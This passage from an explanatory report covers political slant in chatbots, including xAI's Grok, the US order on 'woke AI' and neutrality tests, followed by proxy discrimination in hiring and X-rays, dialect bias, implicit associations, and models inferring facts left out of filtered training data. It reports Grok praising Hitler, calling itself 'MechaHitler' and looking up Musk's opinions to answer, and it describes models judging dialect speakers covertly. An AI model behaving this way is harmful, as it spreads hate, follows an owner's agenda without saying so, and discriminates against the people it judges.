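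Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the choice of source might explain that answer better than the prompt did. Grok seemed to base its conclusion on one or two retrieved documents and state it with confidence. Someone at xAI might have steered it towards partisan sources, or it might have picked one by chance. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about a user's surname and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users deliberately provoked it, and it sometimes contradicted itself when they asked again. xAI switched off Grok's text replies that afternoon.

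Four days later, xAI published an apology and an explanation, reproduced in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). The company said an update to the software that feeds the model had accidentally added abandoned instructions at about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July. For 16 hours, these made Grok too responsive to posts it read on X, including extremist ones. One of the instructions, quoted by 80,000 Hours, was to be "maximally based", internet slang for being unafraid to offend. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

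Outsiders doubted that a few lines could have done this. An expert interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was more likely. Mowshowitz also suspected further training, and quoted an observer who noticed that xAI had recently removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. But Mowshowitz also noted that, by all reports, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account did not. This fits xAI's explanation if both versions ran on the same model, because faulty training should have affected both.

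These explanations can each be partly true. The accidental instructions may have triggered the behavior, but a model with stronger training against hate speech might not have followed them. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with its users. Shortly after xAI restored the public account, he said the company had given up on fixing Grok with a better prompt because every version it tried produced one extreme or the other.

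Grok 4, launched that week, showed that a model can favor its owner's views without any instruction to do so. It sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when asked what it thought about a controversial subject. According to an xAI explanation quoted by the developer Simon Willison, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI and should find out what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis.

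### How far the prompts moved Grok

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts in the summer of 2025 by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The questions came from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the method and results.

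One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok said it could not answer without neutral statistics. In June, it had told an X user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". With the prompt from 6 July, it answered that data linked the left to more incidents of violence. The apparent answer can change depending on whether a model reports deaths or incidents.

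By 11 July, the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An instruction to be politically incorrect or to distrust the media doesn't mention abortion, so the model has to infer how it applies to that issue. xAI could have written a separate instruction for every issue, but this would have made its intentions obvious to anyone reading the published prompt.

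xAI also sells a version of Grok to businesses without these instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the rightward tilt on X came mainly from the prompts. The test could not show the effect of other changes, such as new training or a different choice of posts for Grok to read.

Musk presents these interventions as removing bias that Grok picked up from the web and the media. Ball and Hackemann cite them as an example of an owner using alignment methods to promote a personal agenda. The New York Times results show which way the answers moved but not which answers were correct, so they don't settle this dispute.

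### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It complains, without naming Google, of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order covers the language models that federal agencies buy, and does not regulate chatbots sold to anyone else. It sets two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory.
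- Ideological neutrality: a model must not slant its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas", for which the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

Each new contract must include these principles. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke them and failed to correct the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

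Under the exception for visible judgements, a vendor can comply with the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. A model with openly conservative or progressive instructions might therefore qualify, while one with a hidden preference would not. The truth-seeking principle would still apply to both.

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal purchasing, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. At a minimum, agencies must obtain from a vendor an acceptable use policy, technical documentation of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask how the developer trained and adjusted the model, what the system prompt contains, how the model performed on bias tests, and whether a reseller changed it. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing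 procedures.

Unlike China's standard, the guidance sets no pass mark. This makes the American rule much less intrusive but harder to predict, since each agency has to judge whether a model is neutral.

Supporters can argue that customers may choose what they buy, and that an agency using a chatbot for historical or medical work has good reason to reject one that puts social goals before accuracy. The order also relies mainly on disclosure, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

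Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that pressuring developers to make models more conservative to please officials would undermine trust in the models. Democrats feared that chatbots would start leaning right. Ball and Hackemann describe the Trump administration's demands to remove instructions about diversity as political pressure on AI models in a democracy. The order's wording gives these concerns some basis, because DEI is its only example of a dogma. A company that fears losing contracts might remove any instruction resembling DEI and pay less attention to conservative slant.

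In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, pointed out that the administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without explaining how to define or measure such bias, or how to avoid government censorship. The later guidance lists the documents agencies should request, but these are useful only if people can agree on what a neutral answer looks like.

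### Defining neutrality by approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, explains why a neutral chatbot should not be defined as one that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote by measuring their opinions before and after a conversation and penalising any shift. The model would learn to prevent people from changing their minds, even for good reasons. It might hide important facts, argue against a user who was about to be persuaded, or lie.

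Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, also thinks accuracy is not enough, because a writer can mislead people by choosing which true facts to include. He cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. He thinks this shift alone does not prove bias, which depends on whether the models gave good arguments or left out important information and perspectives.

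His own proposal, maximum equal approval, is that the same percentage of people on every side of a controversial subject should approve of the answer, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. They don't have to agree with it, and it may include views they reject. To apply this definition, a developer surveys each side about several possible answers and chooses the one with the highest level of approval that all sides reach.

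Suppose a developer has three answers to a question about gun control:

| Answer | Approval in camp 1 | Approval in camp 2 | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| B | 62% | 61% | 61.5% | 61% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Answer A has the highest average, but half of camp 2 thinks it misrepresents them. Answer C treats the camps exactly alike and satisfies few people in either. Stray's selection rule picks B, because at least 61% of both camps approve of it. In symbols, the developer chooses the answer with the largest value of

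min(approval in camp 1, approval in camp 2)

The example also shows that the two parts of the definition can conflict. Read literally, requiring equal percentages would rule out B and leave only C. A one-point gap should not matter, since a survey of 500 people in each camp has a margin of error of about six points for the difference. But a fourth answer approved by 80% of one camp and 62% of the other would beat B under the selection rule, because its lower figure is higher than B's, even though it pleases one camp much more than the other. A developer would have to decide how large a gap to accept.

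Someone also has to decide which groups count as camps. American politics has two large parties, but a question about immigration or vaccines may divide people into four groups, some of them very small. Counting the smallest group as a camp lets its members determine the result by rejecting nearly everything, but leaving it out excludes a minority's views, much as a quality filter can.

Approval is also weak evidence that an answer is true. If many people in one camp believe a false claim about an election, they may disapprove of an answer that corrects it. Stray limits the rule to controversial subjects and presents it as a democratic default for when we lack better knowledge. These limits make the rule easier to defend, but whoever separates settled questions from controversial ones will decide many of the cases that people care about most. The rule's advantage over a standard written by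 a company or ministry is that the people whose views are at stake judge how fairly an answer treats them.

### Who does the judging in existing tests

AI companies have mostly made that judgement themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending the Republican position on health care and one for an essay defending the Democratic position. Another language model compares the answers for depth, willingness to answer and treatment of opposing views. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own Claude models about 95% and OpenAI's GPT-5 89%.

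OpenAI's October 2025 test contains about 500 questions on 100 subjects, some in neutral and some in emotional language. A language model grades the answers for faults such as stating personal opinions, covering only one side, or intensifying the user's own slant. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Most real conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher.

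Both companies chose the questions and wrote the grading instructions. Anthropic released its questions, grading prompts and method, so competitors can repeat the test or dispute it, as eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* points out. But outsiders who repeat the test still apply Anthropic's idea of fairness.

The study closest to Stray's proposal, *Measuring Perceived Slant* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), had the public grade the models' answers. It put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that xAI's models had the second strongest perceived slant, after OpenAI's, while Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from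 neutral.

An instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. For example, when given this instruction, a Google model answered the death penalty question with strong arguments from both sides. Users trusted such answers more, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models again. Hall warns that users may see a correct answer as biased and an incorrect one as neutral. A neutral tone can also support the status quo, and supporting it is a political position.

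### The Washington Post's test

A year later, the Washington Post put questions from the same study to six newer models, limiting each answer to 30 words. A reporter read the answers and noted whether each contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one, or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures.

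| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, universal public health insurance, and abolishing the electoral college. Only one of its answers gave exclusively right-leaning arguments. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the conservative principles of its model Arya, but Arya too gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

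Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. On transgender rights, it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public statements. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on certain subjects. The Post sent its questions directly to the models with its own short instructions, so Grok answered without the system prompt it follows on X. The results therefore reflect Grok's training more than the answers X users see.

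The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so each answer would count for about 3.3 points. Claude and Grok would then differ by one answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini would differ by 22, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Post asked every question five times to check for consistency. A language model sorted those answers, and its sorting matched the reporter's 98% of the time, though this shows only that both applied the same categories.

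OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect normal use, in which Claude has more space for context. The word limit probably made one-sided answers more common, but it can't explain the differences between models, because Gemini usually fit both sides into 30 words.

GPT-5.5's result and OpenAI's own estimate come from tests that measure different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request, as Anthropic's test requires, and still take a side when a user asks what should happen. The Post counted an answer as slanted if it left out any side, and did not check whether the arguments were true. A chatbot could therefore do well on the Post's measure and still fail the Forum AI test that Bloomberg Government reported.

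DeepSeek's results vary with the measure used. The earlier study's respondents saw its models as close to neutral, the Post found its newer model among the most left-leaning, and other researchers found that DeepSeek strongly favored the Chinese government. DeepSeek may have changed between versions, and a scale based on American party politics can't detect a preference for the Chinese government.

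The results show little sign that the executive order had changed the models' default answers by June 2026. The test does not measure compliance, because the order applies to what companies sell to federal agencies, and those products may have different instructions. Brookings had earlier given political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as power shifted in Washington.

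Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, was the only one to offer an argument in favor when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. It said that this could strengthen the economy, an answer many people would not want. A company that finds this unacceptable has to exempt some questions from the two-sided rule, and choosing them is again a political judgement.

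## Hiding race and gender from the system: hiring, X-rays and dialect

An employer or a hospital can try a simpler control than those described so far, which is to remove facts that should not matter, such as race or sex, from the data its system receives. A hiring model that never receives an applicant's race or sex can't contain a rule about either, but it can still reproduce much of the old difference between groups through proxies such as the postcode.

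### How a proxy rebuilds a deleted fact

Call the sensitive fact A, for instance an applicant's ethnic group, and the permitted data X. X is a proxy for A if knowing X changes the probability that someone belongs to a group:

P(A | X) ≠ P(A)

Suppose a developer removes A from an employer's records and trains a model on past hiring decisions. For each value x, the model learns what share of such applicants the employer hired. If managers decided purely by group, that share is

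prediction for x = P(group 1 | x) × group 1's hiring rate + P(group 2 | x) × group 2's hiring rate

The model doesn't need to work out anyone's group. It only has to learn that some values of X go with being hired.

Take two groups of equal size, of which the employer hired 40% and 20%. The applicants live in two postcodes. The first holds 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2, and the rest live in the second. A model that sees only the postcode predicts:

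- first postcode: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%
- second postcode: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%

The average prediction is then 0.9 × 38% + 0.1 × 22% = 36.4% for group 1 and 23.6% for group 2. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12.8, which is 64% of its original size.

If a share p of each group lives in its "own" postcode, the fraction of the gap that remains is (2p − 1)².

| Share of each group in its own postcode | Part of the gap that remains |
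|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% |

More of the gap remains when the system can combine proxies. If a second clue, such as a school, separates the groups as well as the postcode does and is otherwise unrelated to it, 78% of the gap remains. Language models can combine far more than two clues, including clues from separate documents, as the next section describes.

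The way an employer uses the predictions can widen the gap between the groups. If it still hires 30% of all applicants but takes them only from the postcode with the higher score, it hires 54% of group 1 and 6% of group 2, compared with the managers' original 40% and 20%.

Researchers found an early form of this problem in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent word meanings. Developers had tried to make words such as job titles neutral by removing the part of each vector that pointed towards "male" or "female". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two such methods and could still recover the gender bias from the distances between the "neutral" words. The methods had scored well because their designers measured bias by the same quantity they had removed.

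### Amazon's hiring tool and anonymised résumés

Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that gave job applicants between one and five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with it. According to passages of the report quoted by the blog Super Punch (2018), the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

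Amazon discovered the problem in 2015 and edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral, but the programs could still disadvantage women in other ways. They also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés but which few people would think to include in a list of gendered words.

Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the tool also returned results almost at random, according to a reprint of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018).

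Language models now screen résumés too, and removing names does not hide applicants' ethnicity or gender from them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that the languages listed on an anonymised résumé were enough for models to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favored résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models to explain each choice sometimes seemed to increase the bias.

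Such tests can mislead, however. *Beyond the Name* (2026), which covers 620 résumés and nine models, warns that an apparent preference for a group may come from the format of the test, such as when a model favors whichever résumé comes first. It also points out that Tan and colleagues removed clues in a fixed order with languages last, so they never measured how much the other clues reveal on their own.

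### Race in X-rays

In hiring, a careful person can often recognize a proxy once someone points it out. Proxies are harder to recognize in medical images, because radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays.

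They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including chest X-rays from hospitals not in their training data. They reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers then looked for a simple explanation, such as differences in build or illness. To test a suspected clue, they either gave models only that clue or removed it from the image.

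| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94–0.96 |

None of these clues comes close to explaining the result. Disease may still contribute, because the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a model on data with equal disease rates in each group. Balancing data usually means discarding some of it, which could also explain part of the fall.

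Damaging the images did not remove the information either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels and was better than chance at 4 × 4. One ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The models still recognised race after the researchers had filtered out the coarse shapes and left only fine texture, to the point where the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

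Gichoya and colleagues conclude that developers may be unable to make imaging models "colorblind", since nobody knows which part of the image to delete. But they trained their models to detect race and did not test whether a model trained to detect disease uses the same information. They suspect it does, because earlier research found that chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. A model could learn this pattern from its training records if doctors had missed more disease in one group.

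The result also doesn't hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately. Any success at predicting race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and it did not carry over well to other hospitals.

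### Judging speakers by their dialect

Text can reveal a writer's background through grammar alone. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners rate the same message in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They asked language models what kind of person would say each version, without mentioning race. They also tested unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

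The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the most common stereotypes of African Americans in US surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the descriptions were much more positive.

T5 was trained on C4, which Google had filtered with the Shutterstock word list. Its open stereotypes were more favorable than any the surveys had recorded among people, but its hidden stereotypes were more negative than any of those recorded. The word list evidently did not prevent the hidden stereotypes.

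The dialect also changed the models' decisions in hypothetical cases. The models assigned its speakers less prestigious jobs. In trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court decides this way, so the figures show the direction of the bias but not its size in practice. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard English could not explain the results.

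Post-training did not solve the problem. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback (people's ratings of its answers). The table gives the average favorability of the models' stereotypes on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Open (about African Americans) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
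| Hidden (about speakers of the dialect) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the open stereotypes was statistically significant. The two models also differ in other ways, so human feedback may not account for all of that change. Larger models also had weaker open stereotypes but stronger hidden ones. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter and train against open racism because they recognise it, while the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. Feedback may even disadvantage African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models, which score answers during post-training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in that dialect.

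### Dialect tests on newer models

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran two tests on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. One test changed only the dialect of a text, and the other only the name of the person it described.

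All 19 models were less likely to call a text professional if it was in African American English, by 77 percentage points on average. They were also less likely to call its writer hireable, by 31 points. Sixteen of the models rated the speakers less intelligent, which is harder to excuse than the gap in professionalism, because "professional" can describe a style that employers conventionally expect. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed from a list of dialect features, so real writing might produce smaller gaps.

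Names had the opposite effect on hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3 and 8 points respectively. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models against the best-known form of hiring discrimination and overcorrected. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that these models favor minorities.

Asking a model to compare candidates directly, as recruiters do when they request a ranking, can increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate matched tweets in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gaps between dialects were mostly small or moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, but they grew when it rated both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

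Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the same effect for German. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models described African Americans favorably when asked about them directly. Developers may have trained their models to be careful with the names of races but not with the names of dialects.

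The latest study, which won a best paper award at a conference on AI ethics in October 2026, tries to separate race from social prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University wrote 260 sentences in four versions each: standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. In an interview with Smith, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), they explain that they had ten downloadable models judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models made more than half a million judgements, and that the main finding was that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

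Speech also gives clues to a person's background. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports that Chinese and Nigerian speakers got lower scores from Google's and OpenAI's models than American and British speakers did for reading the same script.

### Hidden associations in models that pass open tests

Hidden bias extends beyond dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice. One of them, GPT-4, did almost perfectly on a standard test. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it gave that as its answer 98% of the time.

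The researchers then adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. They gave each model a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices, and asked it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

share of wedding words given to Julia + share of office words given to Ben − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no stereotype. In an example from the study's preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, so the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

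The models showed stereotypes on 19 of the 21 subjects tested. In a second test, they had to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. Their choices were again stereotyped on 19 subjects, though less strongly.

In *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), post-training reduced a Llama 3 model's agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. In word pairing, however, the share of answers that linked "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. The word-pairing results need careful interpretation because "black" and "white" are also colors. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share was only 38.5%.

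Sun and colleagues examined the model's activations and concluded that post-training had made it treat the two words as colors. They argue that its training against racism therefore did not take effect. When they inserted activations associated with race into a smaller Llama model, the biased share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, so making race more prominent in the model's processing reduced the bias. But if the original model was treating the words as colors, some of its 91.4% did not reflect prejudice against people.

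Letting a model reason before it answers also helps in some cases. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
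| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning did not reduce associations between ordinary words, such as the negative connotation of "cause", so it doesn't weaken all learned associations. The improvement may depend on the model detecting a stereotype, which it is less likely to do when the cue is a hobby or a turn of phrase.

### Keeping the attribute in order to correct for it

If deletion fails, a developer can keep the sensitive fact instead. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections record patients' race, because otherwise nobody can check whether a model works equally well for patients of every race.

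*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows why such records matter. It analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's screening software. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the software's selections disadvantaged their group by the standards of American employment law. Earlier research had pooled all the vendor's data and found little disadvantage, because differences between positions cancelled out.

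The sensitive fact can also help to correct a model. In the postcode example, suppose the developer leaves the group in the training data. The model learns that members of group 1 have a 40% chance in either postcode and members of group 2 a 20% chance, so it gives the postcode no weight. To score an applicant, the developer runs the model once for each group and averages the results:

(40% + 20%) / 2 = 30%

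Every applicant gets 30%, and the gap disappears. The developer needed data on applicants' groups to train the model but ignores each applicant's group when scoring. The gap disappears completely only because the managers in this example cared about nothing except the group. If they had also disliked the second postcode for its own sake, the scores would still reflect that dislike.

Developers can also build a fairness constraint into training. It may require equal selection rates for each group, equal error rates, or equal scores for two texts that differ only in dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried the dialect constraint on a small Llama model, training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard-dialect version. When the model saw one tweet at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the traits but grew for others, including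 intelligence. Results were also mixed when the model saw both versions side by side. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but less reliably.

The law complicates such corrections. American employment law forbids employers from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. It also restricts practices that disproportionately exclude one group without a business need. Under a common rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. The postcode model would fail this test, since 23.6% is 65% of 36.4%. But an employer that fixed the problem with separate pass marks would be treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and a 1991 law specifically bans adjusting employment test scores on either basis. Averaging over groups is easier to defend because it scores all applicants by the same formula, though the developer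 still has to collect the group data. In the European Union, data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, with limited exceptions. The EU's AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems.

### When deletion is enough

Deletion works when the deleted fact is hard to infer from the remaining data. In the postcode example, a 60–40 split leaves only 4% of the gap. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that the wording of anonymised German résumés written by language models still revealed the applicant's gender, through neutral terms such as "Fachkraft" (skilled worker), but hardly anything about ethnicity. Real applicants might reveal more about their ethnicity, for example by listing the languages they speak.

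Hiding race or gender also works when it had no influence on past decisions, because there is then no disparity for a proxy to reproduce. It can also prevent the system from responding directly to race or gender, such as by favoring certain names, even if subtler clues remain.

A developer can check the first condition by training a second model to guess the deleted fact from the remaining data. If the second model does no better than chance, deletion is probably enough, although a stronger model might still find a pattern. The X-ray researchers ran essentially this test, which was possible only because the hospitals had recorded their patients' race.

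## Conclusions a model reaches from data that passed the filter

Readers can infer some facts from others, much as they can infer an applicant's ethnicity from a postcode. Suppose a developer deletes every page that reports a politician's imprisonment. Other pages may still mention the by-election for the politician's seat, the spouse's weekly trips to a town with a large prison, and a lawyer's complaint about visiting hours there. These pages all pass the filter, but a reader who sees all three can guess that the politician was imprisoned.

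Researchers have tested whether language models reach conclusions that their training data doesn't state. In most of their experiments, every training item was harmless, but the trained model still ended up with knowledge, opinions or preferences that weren't in any of the items.

### Why a hidden fact leaves traces

The general argument is older than large language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, argued in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that every fact is connected to so many others that hardly anyone can tell a perfect lie. Someone who invents a business trip has to invent a client, and then a reason why the boss can't confirm the trip. Liars get caught because they "often fail to imagine all the facts they would need to distort". A developer who wants to hide a fact from a model has the same difficulty, because nobody can list every document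 that bears on it.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that some connections are too weak to use. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. He had supposed that a geologist could catch someone who claimed to have found a driveway pebble on a beach. He reports in *Dark Side Epistemology* that a geologist told him most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so the connection in his own example was also too weak.

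The argument also applies less well to filtering than to lying. Yudkowsky thought silence was safer than a lie, and a data filter mostly leaves things out. Deleting a page doesn't create a contradiction. Rewriting the training data, as Musk proposed, is closer to lying, because every altered statement can contradict unaltered ones. In either case, the traces matter only if the reader can interpret them. Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence, so we can't infer from his essay how much a language model would work out.

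### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this directly by further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about "City 50337", each giving its distance or compass direction from a known city. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements included that fact.

A sketch on a flat map shows why the distances give the place away. Town B lies 14 km east of town A. An unnamed town is 13 km from A, so it lies somewhere on a circle around A, and it is 15 km from B. If x is its position east of A and y its position north of A, then

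x² + y² = 13²

(x − 14)² + y² = 15²

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x = 5, so y must be 12 or −12, which leaves two possible locations for the unnamed town. Town C is 12 km north of A. The unnamed town is 5 km from C if y is 12 and about 24.5 km from C if y is −12, so knowing its distance from C is enough to identify the right location. Three distances are also enough on a globe, unless the known cities all lie on one great circle, such as the equator.

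A filter that checks one statement at a time can't prevent a model from inferring a location from several distances, because one distance from a known point matches every place on a circle. The filter would have to check combinations of statements, and 100 statements contain 161,700 different groups of three.

The real task was harder than the sketch because Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden city and added errors to the distances. They trained ten copies of the model, each on 25,225 statements about five hidden cities. When asked which city the number stood for, the copies gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also picked a typical food of the hidden city 57% of the time, although the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

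The copies seem to have drawn the conclusion during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements into a prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. They did not test how few training statements would be enough. Each hidden city had 5,045 statements, so a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave about 50. That is far more than are needed to locate a city by geometry, but it may be too few for a model that learns by repetition.

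### Coins, functions and failures

In another task, the training data showed single flips of coins with made-up names, and the model had to learn how often each coin landed heads. Telling a coin with 70% heads from one with 80% takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the probability of heads, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more weight to the answer "0.8". From this alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4.

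A third task gave 19 arithmetic functions random names. One function added 14 to a number, and another divided a number by 3 and rounded down. The model saw only inputs and outputs, but afterwards it could write most of the simple functions as code and work backwards from an output to an input. It had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add.

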